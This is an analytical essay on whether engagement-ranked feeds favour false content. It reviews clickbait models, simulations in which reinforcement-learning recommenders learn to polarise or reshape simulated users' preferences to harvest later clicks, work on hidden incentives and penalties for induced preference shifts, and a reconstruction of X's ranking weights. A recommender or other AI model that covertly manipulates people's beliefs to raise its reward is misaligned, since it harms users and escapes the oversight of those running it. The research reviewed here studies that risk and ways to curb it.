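Creators have strong reasons to copy successful posts when a few posts get most of the views. Narayanan describes some creators producing a lot of lower-quality work to improve their chances of a hit. A former social media producer at Fox News said the channel deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments.

Copying successful posts is hard because it is difficult to explain why they succeeded. Narayanan cites a 2016 study in which Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would retweet a post. Their best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than a model that ignored what the post said. A creator can't learn much from one hit, so learning which kinds of post do well probably takes many attempts, or many creators watching each other.

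*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who already know what raises engagement. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a post and how much "gaming", such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, and gaming takes less effort, but users dislike it and skip a post if the gaming outweighs its value to them. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those the user would accept.

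Suppose users accept a post as long as its gaming is no more than its quality plus 1. A creator can then put one unit of gaming into a post with no quality, for an engagement of 1. To beat this, a rival must add some quality so that users tolerate more gaming. Half a unit of quality allows one and a half units of gaming, for an engagement of 2. Competition therefore raises both together, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike, the posts with the most gaming also have the most quality.

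They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had rated posts from their own feeds. They used an angry tone as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Likes are a questionable measure of quality, especially in a debate about whether likes reward it. The two measures were weakly positively correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one.

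However, they also find that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than a random choice among acceptable posts when users are alike and would get some benefit even from a post made with no effort. If gaming takes no effort, creators keep adding it until the post is barely worth reading. Under random choice, creators have no reason to add gaming or quality, so users still get the basic benefit.

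Engagement ranking can even reduce engagement. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which users' tolerance for gaming varies so much that each creator can realistically aim at only one small group. Winning a small group isn't worth much effort, so quality falls sharply, and ranking by quality would produce more engagement. In practice, though, a platform can rarely observe quality directly.

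These results apply only partly to truth. Quality in this model could include fact-checking, which Immorlica and colleagues give as an example of slow and costly work, but it could equally mean good lighting. Users in the model can also see how much gaming a post contains before they decide whether to consume it, so none of them are deceived. The model therefore explains why feeds fill with clickbait better than why they might fill with convincing fakes. If users could not recognise the gaming, they could not avoid it, and creators would have less reason to compensate them with quality.

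### Whether audiences simply want it

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that critics overstate the influence of recommenders. He discusses a *New York Times* podcast about a young man who became a far-right radical after watching YouTube, and asks how different the recommender would have had to be to prevent this. The first video came from a creator who was already popular, and people found new material through each other long before recommenders existed. Cable news also keeps its viewers by running one show after another.

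In his view, the recommender matches supply to existing demand. Between about 2013 and 2017, English-language YouTube had many far-right videos in the style of internet subcultures and almost no left-wing ones, so the recommender would show far-right videos to anyone who liked that style and showed an interest in politics. The young man later changed his mind after watching left-wing creators who used the same style.

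This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that changing the ranking would make false content disappear, but it is weaker against the claim that engagement ranking increases such content. Munger accepts that the recommender "definitely accelerates certain trends", and critics want to know by how much. He also allows that TikTok may be different, because its feed passes information between viewers and creators much faster. If creators respond to the ranking, as in the model of clickbait, then supply and demand are not fixed in advance.

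People can also watch things they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may have wanted the bowl taken away.

They model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective side decides, and it wants to continue with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* until the reflective side has had enough, and nothing afterwards. All the while, the user gives up *W* per item by not doing something else. On average:

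items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, a user who does no impulsive viewing sees five items and gains 2.5. If the platform finds content that raises *p* to 0.5, the user sees six items but gains only 1.5. When *p* is 0.7, the user sees more than seven items and gains almost nothing. Once *p* passes about 0.71, a visit does more harm than good, and the user stops coming.

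The platform sees only the number of items a user views. Sessions would also lengthen if the platform raised *q* by finding content that the user wanted more of on reflection, and in that case the user would benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement is a fair guide to what users want for some kinds of content and a poor one for others, and that a platform can't tell which kind it has from session length alone. Their model doesn't distinguish true items from false ones, but it undermines the inference from heavy viewing to real demand.

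The inference also fails for ambiguous content, but for a different reason. Someone who shares a staged rescue believing it to be real has shown a demand for real rescues, but the recommender records a share of the staged one.

### When distrust costs more than the extra shares

Platforms have their own reason not to fool people, since users who feel deceived may leave. Whether this is enough to stop the system from favouring false content depends on how much the platform loses when users leave and how far into the future the system counts rewards. The following example is invented.

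A creator uploads a staged video of a stranger returning a lost wallet. The feed scores 1 point per like and 5 per share. With a label saying that the scene is staged, the video has a like rate of 0.10 and a share rate of 0.02, so it scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20. Without the label, the like rate stays the same, but the share rate rises to 0.05 because some viewers think the scene is real, which raises the score to 0.35. A feed that counts only immediate reactions therefore ranks the unlabelled version higher.

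Now suppose that the reward also covers later visits, and that a user who stays is worth 10 further points. Let *d* be the amount by which being fooled lowers the chance that a viewer stays. The labelled version wins when

10 × d > 0.15, that is, when d > 0.015

Being fooled has to reduce retention by more than 1.5 percentage points, averaged over everyone who sees the video. If one viewer in ten learns that the scene was staged, more than 15% of those who find out would have to leave, which seems high for one video about a wallet.

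A longer horizon makes the label easier to justify. If a retained user returns at every step and each visit earns one point, the later visits are worth γ/(1 − γ) points, where γ is the discount factor. This is 9 points when γ is 0.9 and 99 points when it is 0.99. The label gives the higher total reward only if being fooled lowers retention by more than 1.7 percentage points when γ is 0.9, or about 0.15 percentage points when it is 0.99.

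The longer horizon helps only if deception drives people away. If viewers never find out, or if they keep coming back because they enjoy arguing about whether the clip is real, a longer horizon favours the unlabelled version even more. A longer horizon also creates an incentive for user tampering.

The platform also has to notice the loss. If about half of users would return anyway, an A/B test would need roughly 1.7 million people in each group to reliably detect a fall of 0.15 percentage points. The largest platforms can run tests that large, and longer tests sometimes reverse the findings of shorter ones. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

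Even a long test misses some damage. If false posts harm the whole platform's reputation, people in both groups may leave at the same rate, so the comparison would show no difference. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a related problem in which engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit, with no warning in the platform's usual figures.

Short-term results can also be misleading. When Facebook tried demoting posts that a model classed as "bad for the world", people opened the app less often, and Narayanan says the company then chose a weaker version. If such a change improves trust only after the test ends, the platform will see only the drop in use.

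A platform could reward reactions and trust that they usually lead to loyalty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the risk with a deliberately simple case, in which an agent can pursue an intermediate goal that matters only as a step towards a final one. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the designers add a reward one-twentieth as large for the intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. The case depends on extreme numbers, but it shows that a small reward for an intermediate goal can be enough to stop an agent from pursuing the final one.

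Creators have even less reason than platforms to add the label. When a disappointed viewer leaves, most of the lost visits would have gone to other people's videos. The creator keeps the extra shares and bears hardly any of the loss, unless the platform ranks the creator's videos lower to account for it.

### The conditions for a predictable result

Knowing that a feed optimises for engagement is not enough to predict that it will favour false or ambiguous content. The prediction becomes reasonable for a particular kind of content when several things are true at once:

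- Inventing the facts, or leaving their status unclear, raises the reactions that carry the most weight.
- Few viewers find out, or the recommender shows the item mainly to people who won't object.
- Creators profit from reach and can make such items cheaply.
- The loss of trust is too small, too slow or too widely spread for the platform's training and tests to register.
- No separate rule demotes the content.

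A false bus timetable does not meet most of these conditions, because its readers discover the error the same day and have no reason to share it. A staged act of kindness could meet all of them. So could a political rumour that a platform shows mostly to people who already believe something similar, although fact-checkers are more likely to catch the rumour.

The argument is stronger in one respect for ambiguous content than for false content. A creator who leaves off a label doesn't have to state anything untrue, viewers who find out may not feel cheated, and a platform that removes false claims may have no rule against leaving off the label. The models neither support nor undermine the claim that people become worse at telling true from false, because none of them allows a user's ability to do this to change.

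## Simulated users: can a recommender learn to change what people believe?

A recommender trained by RL over a long horizon has an incentive to change its users as well as to find items that suit them. Click logs don't reveal users' opinions, and deliberately trying to shift real people's opinions would be hard to justify, so researchers have studied this risk mainly with simulated users. These simulations show that ordinary RL methods can learn to change users to increase their reward. Whether they do depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how opinions change and which opinions lead to more clicks.

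### How a recommendation can affect later rewards

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the reward. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the interests and opinions that are missing from the recommender's records.

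Once the diagram includes that variable, a recommendation can lead to reward by two paths:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers intend the first path. The second makes user tampering "learnable", as Kasirzadeh and Evans call it, if some opinions bring in more reward than others. They say a system exploits tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation but not with a real feed, because nobody can retrain the feed on people it doesn't influence.

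Other work on AI safety has proposed remedies for systems that interfere with their own reward function. Most of these don't help here, because the reward function stays intact and each click still earns the same reward. One remedy that could in principle carry over is to reward the recommender for the clicks the user would have made with their original tastes. But a user who developed an interest in politics independently would then keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

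### Polarising users first and collecting clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a system would learn to tamper. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns 1 point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

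Each of the five simulated users consists of three click probabilities. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. The other users are a moderate left-winger, a centrist and two right-wingers who mirror those on the left. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. The reverse applies to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research by Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation.

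The recommender receives only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value Q of each action and corrects the estimate after every result. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy.

The trained recommender followed a three-stage strategy with left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which helped it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles and collected clicks from users who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on new users whose click probabilities had not appeared in training. It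 showed centrist articles to the centrist user, because no article would change that user.

A simple calculation shows how the strategy can increase total clicks. If the random factor is always 1.1, an invented value, showing the strong left user one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click falls from 0.4 to 0.1. But it raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44, so the total rises if at least eight recommendations remain. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing articles alone. A recommender that counted only the next click would never show the first right-wing article.

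Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then recommends only the most successful source. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that the recommender tampered even though a safer policy was available. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the rule's ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident. Still, the recommender's tampering brought in little extra engagement.

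The simulation provides little evidence about belief. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but the only thing that changes in the simulation is the chance that a user clicks. None of the articles is true or false. A polarised user reads more from one side but doesn't necessarily believe anything new.

### Rewards designed to change opinions

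Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, gave simulated users an explicit political belief. It is a number *u* between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each article has a slant *c* on the same scale. After the user sees an article, the belief moves in proportion to

d(1 − d²), where d = c − u

A user moves towards an article if the gap between their positions is small, and away from it if the gap is larger than 1. A user at −0.4 would move right after seeing an article at −0.1, but further left after seeing one at 0.8. Beliefs also move more in users who have clicked often, so the recommender has to get clicks from users before it can influence them much. Users who receive too many unwelcome articles may leave.

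Sparr trained RL policies with three different rewards and tested them on 1,000 simulated users. The plain policy earned a point for any click and lost a point if the user left. The polarising policy earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and the depolarising policy only for clicks on articles near the centre.

Both manipulative policies worked. The polarising one typically began with mild articles and switched to extreme ones once the user was engaged. By the end it had moved users to the two ends of the scale, although nearly half of the centrists had left. The depolarising policy moved most users towards the centre.

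Under the polarising policy, users clicked on 59% of recommendations and 18% of users left, compared with 60% and 15% under the plain policy. Someone who saw only these figures would struggle to tell which of the two had driven people to the extremes. The depolarising policy did worse, with 51% of recommendations clicked and 23% of users leaving.

The plain policy is a better test of whether tampering arises when nobody asks for it. It shifted beliefs only a little on average. Users gathered around the two peaks that already existed in the population, and fewer of them ended up with extreme views. A difference between the models probably explains the apparent conflict with Kasirzadeh and Evans's findings. Long-horizon RL has an incentive to shift users' beliefs only if doing so increases its reward. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between user and article,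 wherever the user stands, so extreme users are no more valuable as a source of clicks than moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarised users click more.

The mechanism is also uncertain. Sparr contrasts the findings of Bail and colleagues with a 2021 experiment in which Levy encouraged Facebook users to follow news outlets with opposing political views, and their hostility towards the other side fell. The two studies measured different kinds of polarisation, so they don't contradict each other, but it's unclear which effect a recommender would produce in practice. If exposure to opposing articles made people less partisan in what they read, the strategy in the first simulation would fail.

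Sparr says that the thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that it was possible with the techniques of the time. Its polarising policy was rewarded for polarisation, so the result is evidence about what a platform might do on purpose, but only weak evidence about what would happen by accident under an ordinary engagement reward.

### Why a short horizon may not be enough

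*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that counting only immediate reward does not always stop an algorithm from learning to change the data it will later receive. Such a change is called auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable.

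Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it, however much capacity and training it had. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

They tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own past self. In each round the learner can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in that round, while cooperating earns one point more in the next. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, and simple RL learners did.

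The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating, partly because the selection step compared learners after their earlier choices had begun to increase their rewards. Q-learning sometimes failed even without a selection step. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time even though its discount factor was zero.

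Platforms also select recommenders from outside the training process when they run repeated A/B tests. The game shows that a short horizon inside the recommender doesn't rule out manipulation if something outside it selects for later results. But A/B tests are much cruder than population-based training, so the game doesn't show that they produce manipulation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing simulated users a type of article always increased their interest in it. The researchers modelled this on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't.

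A small neural network learned to predict clicks in 20 runs with population-based training and 20 without. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among systems of equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra drift only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that stronger systems are more prone to the problem.

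The researchers built drift into the simulation, so some was certain to occur. They found that the selection step made it larger. The illusory truth effect concerns belief, but the simulation turns it into interest in a topic, and again no article is true or false.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it caused. The remedy largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well for the news recommender.

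### Penalising changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting, before deployment, how a recommender will change people's preferences, and training it to avoid suspicious changes. In its simulation, users gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged.

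The researchers scored each policy on ordinary engagement, based on the user's tastes at the time, and on how well the chosen items would have suited two other sets of tastes. One was the user's initial tastes. The other was the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. The penalised policy learned to maximise the sum of all three scores.

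| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL policy produced 31% more engagement than the short-horizon policy, but it did so by recommending things that the simulated users would not have valued before their tastes changed. The short-horizon policy also changed users' tastes, but by less.

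In Carroll and colleagues' table, the penalised policy gets about 30% less engagement than unpenalised RL and 8% less than the short-horizon policy, though they describe the loss as slight. Simulated engagement doesn't translate directly into time spent in an app, but platforms that measure gains in tenths of a percent would probably not consider losses of this size slight.

A real platform would also have to estimate tastes that it can't observe. The researchers trained a model to do this from simulated histories of recommendations and choices. The model ranked the policies in the right order but overestimated the sum for the worst one, an unpenalised RL policy trained on the model's own simulated users, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A platform could perhaps use such a model to flag a harmful policy, but not to judge how harmful it was.

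The penalty also depends on which changes count as natural. People's tastes change for good reasons, including learning something, and the penalty could apply to a feed that helped them learn. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which RL would manipulate users, and that not every real setting is like this.

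### False content and discernment

None of these simulations includes false articles, but *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the same incentive would make misinformation worse. It suggests that a recommender with a longer horizon could learn to recognise when someone is about to leave and show whatever would keep that person there. A short-horizon feed spreads misleading posts that happen to be engaging, but a long-horizon one might learn which misleading posts would keep a particular person there, and when to show them. Gilbert and colleagues describe this as a move from unintentional misinformation to targeted disinformation.

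"Disinformation" normally implies intent to deceive, which doesn't quite fit a recommender that would recommend a true post just as readily if it had the same effect. The targeting is the more serious part of the prediction. It would happen only if misleading posts retained users better over time than accurate ones, and if the system had enough data to learn this for different kinds of users. The paper offers no experiment on either point, and it notes that the major platforms at the time mostly relied on short-horizon supervised learning.

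In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) did simulate false items, though without RL. They compared five ways of recommending items to 200 simulated users, starting from a pool in which 10% of items were false. When the system recommended the most popular items, an average of 48% of users had recently engaged with a false one, compared with 41% under random recommendations. But false items started with an engagement value of 1.5 and true ones with 1.0, so the researchers had partly assumed this result.

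More surprisingly, two of the personalised methods did better than chance despite the false items' advantage. Matching items to users' interests, or to similar items, brought the figure down to about 26–27%. So personalisation doesn't always promote false content, at least in this model. The researchers set many of the parameters from their own impression of social media because they lacked published figures. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), such modelling choices critically shape a simulation's results.

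Jakobsen and colleagues gave each user a fixed level of naivety, so nobody in their simulation could become better or worse at spotting falsehoods. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots*, allow this ability to change. They define it as

ability = 1 − (1 − T) × P

Here *T* is the user's resistance to disinformation and *P* is how plausible the false claim is. Both range from 0 to 1. Resistance falls as neighbours in the network pass on disinformation and rises as they pass on corrections. If a user's resistance drops from 0.6 to 0.4, their ability to spot a false claim with plausibility 0.5 drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

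This simulation comes closest to the claim that feeds make people worse at telling true from false, but it doesn't test that claim. Bots and neighbours spread the posts, and no recommender learns from the results. The formula also measures only resistance to false claims, so a user who rejected everything would get a perfect score despite showing no discernment. Exposure to disinformation lowers resistance because the researchers wrote the equation that way.

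No known simulation combines a recommender trained on engagement with users whose discernment can rise or fall, so there is no direct evidence from simulations for or against the third claim. The result of such a simulation is hard to predict. People who believe everything might share more, which would reward the recommender for making them credulous, but people who have stopped trusting anything they see might leave.

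### Why manipulation is hard to prove on a real platform

In their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues identify four features that a definition might include:

- Incentive: influencing people raises the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system's behaviour reflects some process of planning how its actions will affect its objective. This makes no claim that the system has a mind.
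- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Definitions that leave out harm cover too much. An RL system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful. But including harm means deciding what would have happened otherwise. A feed could look harmful compared with a chronological feed and harmless compared with a rival app. People will also disagree about whether a given change in someone's politics is a harm.

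Evidence on the other features is hard to get from outside. Researchers need access to a recommender's trained models to study what it has learned, but most platforms keep these models secret, partly to stop people gaming the system. Twitter had published some of its code by 2023, but not its models' trained weights. Companies can examine their own systems, but a clear finding of manipulation would damage their reputation, so they have little reason to look for one or publish it. Asking users isn't reliable either, because they may misunderstand how the feed works, and the question itself may prompt them to say that the feed has changed them.

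There is some indirect evidence in that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, as one would expect if their recommenders had learned to exploit people's reactions. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a sign that real systems may have learned simple forms of manipulation, but they accept that supply, demand and the way posts spread through networks probably explain part of the pattern. The evidence also concerns immediate reactions, and gradual manipulation over months would be harder to detect. Rewarding recommenders for long-term results makes such manipulation possible, and platforms switched to these rewards partly to reduce clickbait.

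Gilbert and colleagues propose that companies publish "Reward Reports", regularly updated documents that explain what a system optimises and why its designers chose that goal. If these reports also stated the horizon, outsiders could at least tell whether a feed had an incentive to change its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Researchers would then have less need to decide which changes are harmful, but a platform has an obvious conflict of interest when its users say they would like to spend less time there.

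## Reconstructing X's ranking algorithm to find where low-credibility posts gain exposure

Li and Gao avoid some of the guesswork in these simulations by starting from a formula that X, formerly Twitter, has published. They rebuilt the platform's ranking model, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and changed only the step that combines predicted reactions into an engagement score. They argue that X's version of this step gives posts from low-credibility sources more exposure than they would get if the feed required signs of thoughtful engagement. On X itself, the low-credibility posts in their data still received far fewer impressions on average than the high-credibility ones.

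Audits of live accounts and the field experiment on nearly 5,000 X users that Nature Asia (2026) summarises both measure the effect of a whole feed. Neither method can change one part of the ranking formula while keeping the rest fixed.

### The weights X has published

X released much of its ranking code in March 2023. The code left out the weights, but a readme file supplied them, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an analysis from a New York University research centre. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost (then called a retweet) 1.0 and a reply 13.5. Social Media Today lists other weights, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

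These weights apply only to predicted reactions, but people often misread them as points for reactions a post has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, corrects one popular example. Reporting a post has a weight of −234 in that code, 468 times the size of a like's weight, so people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, however, and if the model gives a viewer a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, this lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as a fall of 4.7 percentage points in the chance of a like.

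Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 30 ranking weights in the code X released in 2025, all set to 0.0 because X fills in the real values when the system runs. A January 2026 release described a new model but again omitted the weights, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X added working weights on 13 August 2026. The reply weight was now 5.0, while a like was still worth 0.5 and copying a post's link was worth 20.

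### Why likes can make up for missing replies

Because X adds up the weighted predictions, a higher chance of one reaction can offset a lower chance of another at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, 27 extra percentage points in the chance of a like add as much to the score as one extra point in the chance of a reply. Under the August 2026 weights, only ten extra points are needed. A post likely to get few replies can therefore still rank well if it is likely to get many likes. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility".

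They think it matters because reactions take different amounts of thought. Dual-process theory separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, and they use it to class likes and reposts as fast, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment) as slow. Earlier research links the sharing of false content to haste and emotion. If unreliable posts attract mostly fast reactions, those reactions can make up for the posts' lack of slow ones in a weighted sum.

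Li and Gao prove that changing the weights cannot stop likes from substituting for replies. Any formula that lets fast reactions, such as likes, replace slow ones, such as replies, at a constant rate ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. To prevent the substitution, the platform needs a formula in which a like adds less to a post's score when replies are unlikely.

### How Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker

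Researchers cannot download X's full system and run it. According to *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026), the system needs private data about each user, and X had not published the files needed to build the whole program. Li and Gao instead trained a smaller ranker based on the 2023 design. In August 2026, X's head of product said outsiders could now run some parts of the system, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

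Li and Gao analysed 40.3 million posts from May to November 2024 that contained election keywords. They rated sources by matching the links in posts to two lists of websites. The low-credibility list combines several existing lists of misinformation sites. They compiled the high-credibility list by hand from mainstream news outlets across the political spectrum. About 2.2% of posts received a label, 0.82% low and 1.38% high, partly because only a tenth of the posts contained a link.

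The rebuilt ranker predicts the chance of a reply, repost, like or quote from 18 features, such as the author's follower count, the length of the text and the time of day. None of the features describe the viewer or what the post says, whereas X's 2023 ranker used several thousand features, including information about the viewer. Li and Gao used the weights X published in 2023 for replies, reposts and likes. That list had no weight for quotes, so they chose 2.0.

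They then simulated what happens to each post:

1. The post receives exposure in proportion to its score, with about 101 exposures for a post with the median score.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone reacts. About 22% of posts get a reaction.
3. For those posts, the number of each reaction depends on the exposure and the predicted probability, with random variation fitted to the real data.

Li and Gao drew 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts and ran this simulation 100 times for each scoring formula. Before testing any changes, they checked the simulation against the real data and found that the average numbers of replies and other reactions were close. Among labelled original posts, low-credibility ones received 22.1% of simulated exposure, compared with 20.6% of real impressions.

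The simulation tests how much exposure each formula gives to different posts. It can't explain why misinformation "propagates faster", the question in the paper's title, because a simulated repost does not show the post to anyone new and exposure fades on the same schedule whichever formula is used.

### Fewer replies for the same total engagement

The central finding comes from real posts, without simulation. Li and Gao compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had received the same total engagement, because high-credibility posts attract more engagement overall.

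| Average per post | Low-credibility | High-credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The last row leaves out likes, which makes the difference look larger. With likes included, replies make up only about 12% and 15% of the average totals. Still, people did respond differently to the two groups of posts. Part of that difference may come from who wrote the posts, because Li and Gao matched them on total engagement but not on author, and accounts with more followers tend to get a larger share of replies whatever they link to.

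### A threshold for predicted replies

Li and Gao propose a gate that lowers a post's score if few people are likely to reply to it or quote it:

S = S_additive × σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

S_additive is X's weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of that sum from replies and quotes. The threshold θ sets how much slow engagement a post needs. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps 0 to 0.5, so a post exactly at the threshold keeps half its score. The scale controls how sharply the penalty changes around that point.

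In an invented example where neither post is likely to be quoted, X's formula ranks a post with a 10% chance of a reply, a 50% chance of a repost and an 80% chance of a like above one with respective chances of 15%, 5% and 10%. The first post's weighted sum is 1.35 + 0.50 + 0.40, or 2.25, and the second's is 2.125.

If θ is 2 and the scale is 0.5, the first post's 1.35 of slow engagement means the gate multiplies its score by about 0.21, leaving 0.48. The second post has 2.025 of slow engagement, so its score is multiplied by about 0.51, leaving 1.09. The second post's extra five percentage points in the chance of a reply now outweigh the first post's large lead in likes and reposts.

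### Changing the weights and adding the gate

Li and Gao define the "credibility gap" as the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. The gap was negative from the start. Among labelled original posts, a low-credibility post received about a third as many impressions on X as a high-credibility one. When Li and Gao say that a formula narrows the gap, they mean that it pushes low-credibility posts further behind.

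Of the 2,083 combinations of weights tested, 74.3% left low-credibility posts less far behind than before. Halving the reply weight had this effect. The weights X published in August 2026 made no statistically significant difference. Some combinations pushed low-credibility posts further behind, but those that kept posts in nearly the same order as X's formula achieved at most 24.3% of the gate's effect. The best combination, which ignored everything except quotes, achieved 74.6%.

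With θ at 1, the gate pushed low-credibility posts a further 37.8 exposures behind. Li and Gao also report that these posts' share of total exposure fell, in relative terms, by 5.0% when θ was 1 and by 8.1% when it was 2. The corresponding 6.4% rise for high-credibility posts at the stricter setting implies that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% of simulated exposure to about 41%.

That benefit is modest, but it seems to have little downside. For the same total exposure, predicted engagement rose because the gate moved exposure towards posts that the ranker scored higher. The same ranker both chose the posts and produced this prediction, so a platform would need an A/B test to confirm it.

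### How much of the effect comes from quick reactions

Li and Gao removed likes and reposts from the score by setting both weights to zero, which produced only 6.9% of the gate's effect. This suggests that the main problem is not that likes and reposts stand in for replies.

This follows from the published weights. At the average predictions for the matched posts, likes and reposts together supply about 14% of a low-credibility post's score and about 12% of a high-credibility post's. Replies already supply most of the score in both groups, which leaves little substitution to remove.

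Li and Gao also tested a gate that required fast reactions instead of slow ones. If the original gate works mainly by demanding thoughtful engagement, the fast version should not help. Yet it narrowed the gap by roughly two-thirds as much as the original did (12.1 exposures less than the original's 37.8). High-credibility posts tend to have higher predicted engagement of several kinds, and both gates probably work largely by amplifying that advantage.

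Li and Gao base their case on the finding that their gate demotes posts that rely heavily on likes and reposts, while the alternative gate promotes them. This shows that their gate responds to the mix of reactions, but not that the mix accounts for most of the change in exposure.

The gate may also make little difference that users would notice. It left the top 10% of posts unchanged, along with at least 98% of the top 20%, which Li and Gao present as reassurance that the feed would stay engaging. But X gathers a few thousand candidates for each request and shows about 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so most posts in the middle of the ranking are never shown. The simulation gives every post exposure in proportion to its score, so changes in the middle contribute to the 8% reduction. The reduction could be much smaller in a real feed, though the comparison is rough because the simulation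 ranks posts from the whole sample rather than one user's candidates.

### Unreliable sources and misleading claims

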